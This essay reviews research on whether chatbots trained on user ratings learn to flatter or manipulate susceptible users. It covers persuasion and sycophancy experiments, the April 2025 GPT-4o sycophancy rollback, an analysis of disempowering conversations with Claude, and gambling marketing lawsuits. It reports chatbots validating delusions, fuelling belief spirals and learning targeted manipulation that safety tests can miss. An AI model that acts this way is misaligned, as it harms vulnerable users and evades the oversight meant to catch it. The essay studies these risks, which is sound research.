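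Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to trick the chatbot. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to the original wording and a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. Two messages in a paired test can therefore produce different replies for reasons unrelated to the user's susceptibility, so a tester who varies the cue should repeat the comparison with many wordings.

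For targeted manipulation, importance sampling is most useful before or early in training, while harmful replies are still rare. It could measure how often the starting model manipulates, which strongly affects the best policy under a KL penalty. But an accurate starting rate may not be enough to predict exploitation, since the relative probability of harmful replies didn't predict it in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues.

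Once a chatbot has learned to target people, it often gives susceptible users harmful replies, and one or two conversations with such a user will usually reveal them. The hard part is finding such a user. Importance sampling doesn't help with that, and it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Angell and colleagues tested single replies to fixed sets of prompts and propose simulating ordinary users as a next step.

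Jones and colleagues account for differences between prompts in their forecasts, but they assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those after release. A benchmark without user profiles violates that assumption. Even a random sample of real users can mislead if susceptible people form a small, distinct group. When one user in 1,000 is susceptible, a test with 100 users has a 90% chance of including no susceptible users. The ten riskiest prompts then all come from resistant users, and a line fitted to them does not reveal a group with a 90% rate of harm. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 1,000 users includes about 20 of them, but the harm is then visible without a forecast.

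The forecasts should work better if susceptibility varies by degree. A small test would then include some moderately susceptible users, and the chatbot's replies to them would indicate how it treats the rarer users who are even easier to influence.

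## How much people differ in susceptibility

In the training experiments, researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward manipulation. Only studies of people can show whether real users differ as much and as visibly. Experiments on political persuasion mostly find small differences between people. Studies of flattery and emotional dependence find larger ones, but often can't establish the cause.

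### Political persuasion

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants were randomly assigned to watch real campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. On average, a campaign ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could be due to chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

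These results make large differences between parties unlikely, but a few people in every party could still be very responsive. If 2% of viewers moved by 2 points and everyone else by 0.01, the average would still be about 0.05 points.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses further randomized trials to argue that almost everyone shifts their opinion at least slightly in the direction of the information they receive, even when they dislike it. In a summary of the draft, Coppock added that people shift by about the same amount. If this also holds for a chatbot's arguments, few users would shift in the opposite direction, and a chatbot rewarded for changing opinions would try to persuade everyone.

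### What personal information adds

Microtargeting means fitting a message to the recipient's characteristics, so studies of it test whether using those characteristics makes persuasion more effective. In 2023, MIT News reported on experiments by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, who selected different political ads for different people. Selecting by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that worked best overall. Adding more attributes did not help further. In a second experiment, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeting did no better than showing everyone a single pretested ad on the same issue.

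The first tests with language models gave mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics and politics shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for its best generic message, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), people found ads more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The paper estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads.

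A much larger study followed in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models personal information in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the person's explanation of it, into the prompt.
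- They trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with these details and nine others, such as age, gender and party.
- They used a reward model, which also had all these details, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Personal information added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a chatbot can learn to mislead people without knowing who is susceptible. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found no clear advantage for customized messages over a single generic one.

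The reward-model method is the closest of the three to a chatbot that learns what works on each person. Its small gain suggests that demographic and political details are weak cues to what works on someone. But none of those details describes how much a person enjoys flattery or trusts a machine.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, at first reported a larger benefit from personal information. They had 900 people hold ten-minute debates with another person or with GPT-4, and gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. GPT-4 without the information raised those odds by 22% over the same baseline, which could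 be chance.

The original paper also reported a significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4, but that result came from a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues estimate that personal information raised the odds by 49%. The confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the experiment is compatible with no benefit and with a very large one.

People can differ widely in susceptibility even when personalizing messages gains little. Suppose one ad moves Maria by 10 points and Tom by 1, and another ad moves each of them half as far. Maria is ten times as susceptible as Tom, but the first ad works best on both, so personalization gains nothing. It helps only when different people respond best to different messages. A chatbot that singles out susceptible users also relies on people differing in which messages work best on them.

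### Who prefers flattery

People differ in whether they prefer sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, well above the third expected by chance, and 45.4% chose one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the rest to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The topic of conversation did not significantly predict which chatbot people chose.

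Average ratings also favour agreeable chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They exchanged about as many messages with each (3.57 and 3.28 per discussion, respectively), so training on conversation length would have rewarded flattery less than training on ratings.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people were 13% more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot, which also made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. These averages don't show who responds most, and no trait the researchers measured significantly changed how much the sycophancy improved people's view of the chatbot. The researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible, including people who are neither vulnerable nor naive about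 technology. That warning is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that everyone is equally susceptible, because the researchers may not have measured the traits that matter.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes very different reactions among ChatGPT users. Some felt that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, and some lost confidence in their work when they realized the praise had been flattery. Others valued the support and felt it had improved their mental health. The study is qualitative, so it can't establish how common each reaction is.

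### Who becomes dependent

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional signals. A chatbot could easily observe such signals, but a person who confides in a chatbot doesn't necessarily rate manipulative replies higher.

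The same project included a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants' average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28 minutes. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

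People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Dependence was also higher among people who had used companion chatbots before, who trusted ChatGPT more or who were older. A chatbot with a long memory could learn or infer most of these things about a user.

The trial shows which participants ended up dependent, but not whether the chatbot made them so. Participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The researchers measured trust at the end, when it could have been a result of dependence. They had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they describe the findings about personal traits as exploratory.

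Comparisons between the randomly assigned versions give better evidence about cause and effect. Among people with high dependence after the first week, those who used the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. So the version designed to be more emotionally engaging did not do the most harm to the people who seemed most at risk. But Fang and colleagues tested many such combinations, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

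Even a real link between a trait and susceptibility may be too weak for targeting. Suppose a personality score correlates with susceptibility at 0.3, which would be fairly strong for a personality trait, and both follow a bell curve. Someone in the top tenth on the personality score then has about a 6% chance of being among the most susceptible 2%, compared with 2% for a random person. The likelihood ratio is about 3, far below the 49 needed for targeting when susceptible users reward manipulation as much as resistant users punish it. A chatbot would need to combine many such cues or find a much better one.

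### Why individual differences are hard to measure

Since nobody can observe how the same person would respond both with and without a message, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, estimate the average effect for people who share characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the message and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it. If people receive the message at random, researchers can estimate $\tau(x)$ by comparing similar people who did and didn't receive it.

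Athey and colleagues used data from over 53,000 New York college students, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018. For 2017, a machine-learning method predicted effects ranging from roughly 0 to 15 points across students. When they checked the method's predictions against outcomes, the real differences between students were about 55% to 79% as large as predicted, depending on the year and the data used. Whether a student was still enrolled separated strong from weak responders about as well as the method's predictions did.

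Noise in ratings can also make some people look unusually susceptible when they aren't. Suppose that everyone is equally susceptible, but that each rating varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher gets one rating of a flattering reply and one of an honest reply from each person, then picks the 2% whose ratings most favor flattery. This group's apparent gain from flattery will exceed the average by about 3.4 points, by chance alone. With 20 ratings of each kind per person, the excess shrinks to about 0.8 points.

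Companies can collect that many ratings from a regular user. Persuasion experiments can't easily repeat the measurement, because the first argument may already have changed the opinion the second one is meant to change.

Rare groups are even harder to study. If 2% of people are highly susceptible, the trial by Fang and colleagues included about 20 of them across nine conditions, and the debate study by Salvi and colleagues included about 18 across twelve. Neither team could have detected such a group without already knowing how to recognize its members.

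### Vulnerable people and movable people

A *vulnerable* person would suffer badly from a harmful reply, while a *movable* person changes their behaviour or their rating in response to it. These may not be the same people. Athey and colleagues tested for a similar overlap in a study of reminders sent to students. Someone who could send only half of the reminders might reasonably choose the students least likely to apply without one. The table compares this choice with others, using the 2017 data.

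| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than 33% |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects predicted by machine learning | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects predicted by a simple model | About 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need help most was worse than choosing at random. Many of them were apparently so far from applying that a text message made no difference. The simple model captures this by assuming that a reminder adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to the log-odds of applying:

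$$P(\text{apply}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha(x)-\beta t)}$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ reflects how inclined a student already is to apply, and $t$ is 1 with reminders and 0 without. If $\beta$ is 0.27, reminders raise a 50% chance of applying to 57%, but a 5% chance only to about 6.4% and a 95% chance to about 96%. Reminders have the greatest effect on undecided students.

Encouragement to gamble could work in a similar way. A recovering gambler who is determined never to bet again has a lot to lose, but may be furious if a chatbot suggests one more game. Someone with smaller debts who is already about to go out and gamble may be delighted. Training on ratings would teach the chatbot to encourage the second gambler, because encouragement improves only his ratings. The simulated users in the therapy experiment were like him because they rewarded approval of something they already wanted to do.

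Targeted manipulation therefore harms the most vulnerable people only to the extent that they can also be influenced. A safety test that includes only people with the most serious problems could miss the people a chatbot has learned to exploit. Athey and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ in other settings. Months of conversation are also a much stronger influence than a text message, and might sway people whom a reminder can't.

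### Susceptibility as a passing state

A person's susceptibility can vary by topic as well as over time. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal information had a clear advantage over human opponents on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions. Its advantage was not statistically significant on topics where people had strong opinions, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the advantage differed between topics.

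Some relevant states last long enough for a stored profile to capture them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who started one point lonelier than others on a four-point scale were still about 0.88 points lonelier four weeks later. Other states can develop within a conversation.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. In the model, vaccines are safe, but a simulated user starts out thinking they are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the more likely she thinks an answer is, the more often she voices it. The chatbot responds with either a true finding picked at random or whatever finding, real or invented, best supports the opinion she just voiced. She assumes every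 finding is true and picked at random.

In the simulation, each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. If she first voices a doubt about vaccines and the chatbot supports it, her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the same doubt again. A second supportive reply raises it to 69%. Once reports for danger outnumber reports for safety by twelve, her belief is above 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

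In simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, an impartial chatbot almost never caused such a spiral, while one that always flattered caused it in half of them. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

All the simulated users start with the same beliefs and reason in the same way, so no profile could predict which of them will be misled. The opinion a user voices early on and the findings she hears about depend on chance. The harm is concentrated on some users even though the chatbot follows the same rule with everyone. But each message reveals something about what the user currently believes, which is all the chatbot needs to select what to agree with.

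Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose truths that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. A warned user was at greater risk from moderate sycophancy than from extreme sycophancy, because she quickly noticed the extreme kind. With both remedies, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. In that case, true but selective evidence misled the warned user more often than invented evidence did, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

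This simulation uses invented numbers, so it can't show how often real people spiral. It does show that a large difference in outcomes doesn't prove a large difference between people.

If susceptibility is a temporary state, the 2% in the earlier models can refer to conversations instead of people. A chatbot that manipulates users only in those conversations would behave well in the other 98%, but the harm would reach many more users. Someone who has 50 conversations, each with an independent 2% chance of finding them susceptible, has a 64% chance of being manipulated at least once. A developer who looks for a small group of badly affected users might find none.

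### Which kinds of influence fit the model

Manipulation concentrates on a minority only if a few people reward it and most reject it. Political persuasion doesn't seem to meet this condition, because people of different parties respond similarly, tailoring a message to someone's personal details adds little, and arguments rarely backfire. Training a chatbot to persuade would therefore do little to teach it to leave most users alone.

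Some people like flattery and others dislike it, but those who like it may not be a minority. In the experiment with three chatbots, just over half of people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. If likes and dislikes are equally strong, flattering everyone increases total reward when more than half of users like it. This comparison is rough because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone feels, but it suggests that a chatbot with no cues about who likes flattery could learn to flatter everyone. With good cues, it could flatter about half of its users and be more candid with the rest.

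Emotional dependence is a better candidate for concentration on a few people, because heavy use and emotional use vary greatly between users and leave visible signs. Evidence is missing on whether replies that deepen dependence earn better ratings from the people who become dependent.

Encouraging a relapse or a reckless bet probably fits best if, as Williams and colleagues assume, most people would object to it. None of these experiments measured how many people would like such advice and how many would object. Researchers can't ethically give it to people at random to find out, so the evidence has to come from conversations and sales campaigns that have already taken place.

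## Evidence from deployed chatbots and gambling marketing

Company records and court cases can show that a few people suffer most of the harm from a product, but they often don't show why. The system may treat susceptible people differently (*selective treatment*). It may treat everyone alike but hurt some people more (*unequal harm*). Or the people at risk may seek out harmful material or use the product more (*self-selection*).

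For a chatbot, the number of times a user can expect to come to harm is

$$n \times m \times v$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations on risky topics, $m$ is the share of them in which the chatbot gives a harmful reply, and $v$ is the chance that such a reply hurts the user. Suppose that a company finds nine cases of harm per 100 lonely users and one per 100 other users. Any of the three explanations could produce these figures.

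| Group | Risky conversations per user | Share with a harmful reply | Chance that the reply hurts the user | Cases per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Lonely users, selective treatment | 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Lonely users, unequal harm | 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Lonely users, self-selection | 9 | 10% | 10% | 9 |

Smaller differences can also combine. If each of the three factors is twice as large for lonely users, they suffer eight times the harm.

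Self-selection is a plausible explanation for why manipulation is concentrated on the most susceptible users, since it accounts for much of the exposure to harmful content on social media. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who are strongly motivated to find it. But a recommendation system can also use these people's clicks to learn what they respond to and show them more of it.

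### An update that flattered everyone

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had realized something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

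OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

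A simple calculation shows how the weight on user ratings could matter. Suppose that thumbs ratings have a weight of $w$ in the total reward and the main signal has a weight of $1-w$. If flattery lowers the main signal by $c$ and raises a user's thumbs rating by $g$, it increases total reward when

$$w > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

With $c = 1$, flattering a user whose rating rises by 1 increases the reward only if thumbs ratings have more than half of the weight. For a user whose rating rises by 9, they need only more than a tenth. At a weight of 60%, flattering either user increases the reward, but at 20% only flattering the more susceptible one does. A company that reduces the weight after complaints about general flattery could therefore end up with a system that flatters only a few people, which is harder to notice. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

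OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

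The A/B tests relied on users' approval to judge a model that OpenAI had trained partly to win approval, so they would probably have favoured flattery however many people took part. Many users received the flattery and the averages improved, so dilution wasn't the problem here.

The update is much weaker evidence about targeting, because the reported flattery was general and OpenAI didn't compare how the model treated different users. The only hint of selective treatment is that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Encouragement to act on impulse is plausibly more harmful to someone about to stop taking vital medication than to someone choosing a haircut, but OpenAI's account doesn't measure harm to users.

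Before the release, OpenAI's main warning was its expert testers' doubts. If the model had flattered only a small group of susceptible users, those testers would probably have noticed nothing odd. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Those measures should help against another problem that affects users generally, but they would catch targeted flattery only if the tests included the cues that trigger it.

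### Ratings of disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, in which a person's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

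Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion, from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

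| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

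The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so. The grades are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's grade, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

Even a low rate can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

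Self-selection explains part of the pattern. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. Users also tended to seek the kind of response they received. When the chatbot risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, people described everyday events as evidence of a conspiracy against them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated, much like the spirals Chandra and colleagues simulated.

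The same model graded four features of users that the researchers expected to accompany disempowerment: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and a tendency to treat it as an authority. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each feature became more severe.

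This link doesn't show that Claude singles out vulnerable people. Claude may agree with them more readily, but they may also ask for validation more often. The grading could create part of the link too, because one model assessed both the user and the chatbot's behaviour from the same transcript, and an emotional conversation might raise both grades.

Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when users were more vulnerable. The association was strongest for attachment and for treating the chatbot as an authority. Since all these conversations already had a problem, the difference suggests that some people are more likely to act on a bad reply. But the vulnerable users' conversations may have contained more of the severe cases.

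Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated interactions.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up share when there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share when there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
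| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for some harms that they notice. Someone who sends the chatbot's message to an ex-partner and regrets it may come back and leave a thumbs down, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against him has no reason to complain. Most users who acted on a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

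These ratings come from real users, whereas the training experiments used simulated ones. But they don't show that disempowering replies increase reward, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more honest reply. Suppose that people who are attached to a chatbot give it a thumbs up 90% of the time whatever it says, while other people do so 70% of the time. If attached users have more of the disempowering conversations, those conversations will get better ratings even if the distortion itself doesn't raise them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so differences between topics probably don't explain it, but differences between users still could.

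If attached users approved of every reply equally, distorted replies would have no advantage under GRPO. Training on the same ratings with KTO could still make a chatbot behave badly, because KTO would reinforce whatever replies these users happened to receive.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability also rose. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether users had become more vulnerable, more willing to mention their problems, or more likely to leave a rating when they were vulnerable. The last possibility matters for training because it could mean that susceptible people supply a larger share of the ratings than of the conversations.

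Developers often train on a preference model's scores instead of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the samples grew. It would have risen if the model had strongly favoured such replies.

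This preference model thus didn't show the strong preference for disempowerment that the raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't steer the chatbot away from disempowering replies either. The result is an average over all 360 conversations, so it could hide a shift towards disempowerment in some and away from it in others. The grader was also noisy and sometimes classified seemingly equivalent replies differently.

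Privacy restrictions confined the analysis to single conversations, which is its main limitation for studying concentration. At a rate of 0.076%, the December sample contains about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorting beliefs. These could come from 1,140 people or from 100 people with about 11 each.

### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, gives estimates for people instead of conversations. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, these percentages amount to about 560,000, 1.2 million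 and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added.

The estimates show how many people display signs of distress or attachment, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Someone with suicidal thoughts may turn to a chatbot because of a crisis that began elsewhere (self-selection). The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT treats these people differently or how they rate its replies.

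Weekly figures don't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, they make up 0.15% of users over a year. If everyone has an independent 0.15% chance each week, about 7.5% of users show such signs at least once in 52 weeks. The yearly share is probably between the two, since a crisis can last for weeks and then pass.

OpenAI based its estimates on what people write, and a chatbot has access to the same text. But suppose a group makes up 0.15% of users, and manipulation gains as much reward from each person inside the group as it loses from each person outside it. A cue would then have to be about 670 times as common inside the group as outside it before manipulating the people who show it increased expected reward. An explicit statement of suicidal intent could be that distinctive. Even so, it would be a useful cue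 for manipulation only if people in crisis reward manipulative replies, and the estimates provide no evidence that they do.

### A betting company's valuable customer

A problem gambler, whom the English courts call RTM to protect his identity, sued Sky Betting and Gaming, a company that adapted its marketing to customers' behaviour. He reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years. His claim covers roughly 2017 to early 2019. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that he said he received an average of two marketing emails a day during that period.

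The company held about 500 regularly updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. It used them to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model estimated how likely people who bet on sport outside matches were to also bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage the most receptive customers. Another flagged customers with abnormally high activity on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

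The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those at greatest risk of harm. Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the trial judge describing a continuous feedback loop in which customers' responses to marketing helped shape later campaigns. A model that ranks people by expected spending can pick out addicted people without any information about addiction, just as the chatbot in the colour experiment needed no information about gullibility.

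The company also had rules for suppressing marketing to high-risk customers, but they never applied to RTM. The judge found that the financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. For example, a rule that stopped marketing to anyone who lost £5,000 in a month would protect someone who earns £20,000 a month and loses a quarter of it, but not someone who earns £1,500 and loses it all. Like a penalty based on a population-average model, a uniform limit can miss the people whom a given loss harms most.

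All three explanations may apply to RTM. He was already gambling heavily, the models selected heavy gamblers for extra marketing, and a bonus offer is more dangerous to someone who can't stop. One man's case can't show how much each contributed, and it doesn't show whether the company sent him more marketing than it sent to customers who spent as much without having a gambling problem. In a separate investigation of the company's advertising cookies in early 2023, the UK data regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, though targeting by expected spending wouldn't require that intention.

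The law remains unsettled. In January 2025, the High Court ruled that RTM had not validly consented to the cookies, the use of his data or the marketing, partly because his gambling problem had impaired his choices. In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). It held that consent depends on what a customer communicates and whether the circumstances meet objective standards, not on what the customer was thinking or whether he was vulnerable.

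The Court of Appeal also rejected an argument from the company and the data regulator that consent might depend on whether the company knew, or should have known, about a customer's gambling problem. On the court's view, a company could still have a customer's valid consent to marketing even if its models detect his gambling problem, although other rules might restrict how it uses his data.

The Court of Appeal also rejected the trial judge's finding that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized marketing, which weakened some of the factual support for the targeting account. It rejected her conclusion that profiling him for marketing was necessarily unlawful, but didn't dispute that the company had processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. The case was due to return to the High Court, but in September 2026 the UK Supreme Court recorded in *Hestview Limited and another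 (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) that RTM had received permission for part of a further appeal. No court has yet decided how much of his loss the marketing caused.

Lee Gibson's case shows a similar overlap between a customer's value and his alleged vulnerability. Gibson lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. Cooley's *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers* reports that a VIP team managed his account for much of that time. He argued that Betfair knew, or ought to have known, that he was a problem gambler. The High Court held that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care to prevent such harm, and he lost his appeal in December 2025, as 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute* reports. People who sue have usually lost a great deal, so neither case shows how gambling companies treat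 their customers in general.

The marketing team at Sky Betting and Gaming chose its tactics deliberately, as did the scammer and the bank in the economic models, which limits the comparison with chatbots. The gambling case supports the narrower point that models of customer behaviour used to pursue revenue can disproportionately select people at high risk of harm without anyone intending it.

### Records that would separate the explanations

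A company with access to its users' full histories could test each explanation directly. In the simplest cases, the results would look like this:

| Comparison | Selective treatment | Unequal harm | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risky conversations per user | Same in both groups | Same in both groups | Higher for susceptible users |
| Replies to the same message with a different user's profile and history | Change with the user | Stay the same | Stay the same |
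| Effect of the same harmful reply | Same in both groups | Worse for susceptible users | Same in both groups |

The easiest step is to count conversations per user, which would show whether the 1,140 severe conversations came from a few people or many. For the second comparison, the company could run paired tests on real messages, changing the user's profile and memory in some pairs and the message's tone in others.

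Even if the replies change with the user, training on ratings may not be the cause. The company could check by running the same conversations through the versions of the chatbot from before and after that training. If harmful replies to susceptible users rose from 1% to 20% while those to everyone else stayed at 1%, the training would be the likely cause. If both versions gave susceptible users harmful replies 20% of the time, the behaviour would have come from something else.

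A company can ethically measure the effect of harmful replies by randomly giving some users a version with stronger protections and comparing how each group fares later. A betting company could stop marketing to a random selection of customers at each level of spending, then compare their losses with those of similar customers who still receive offers. If stopping the offers reduced losses much more among problem gamblers than among other customers who spent as much, the same marketing would be hurting problem gamblers more.

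Timing also matters because heavy betting can be both a cause and a result of marketing. A man who starts betting more may receive better offers, which may then lead him to bet even more. Annual totals would show only that he bet heavily and received a lot of marketing. Dated records of each offer and bet would show which rose first, but measuring how much the offers added to his losses would require random variation in the offers.

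Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews, analysis of several conversations with the same person, and randomized trials. Outside researchers could conduct interviews and small trials, but only the companies have the conversations, ratings and stored memories needed to replay what happened to their users.
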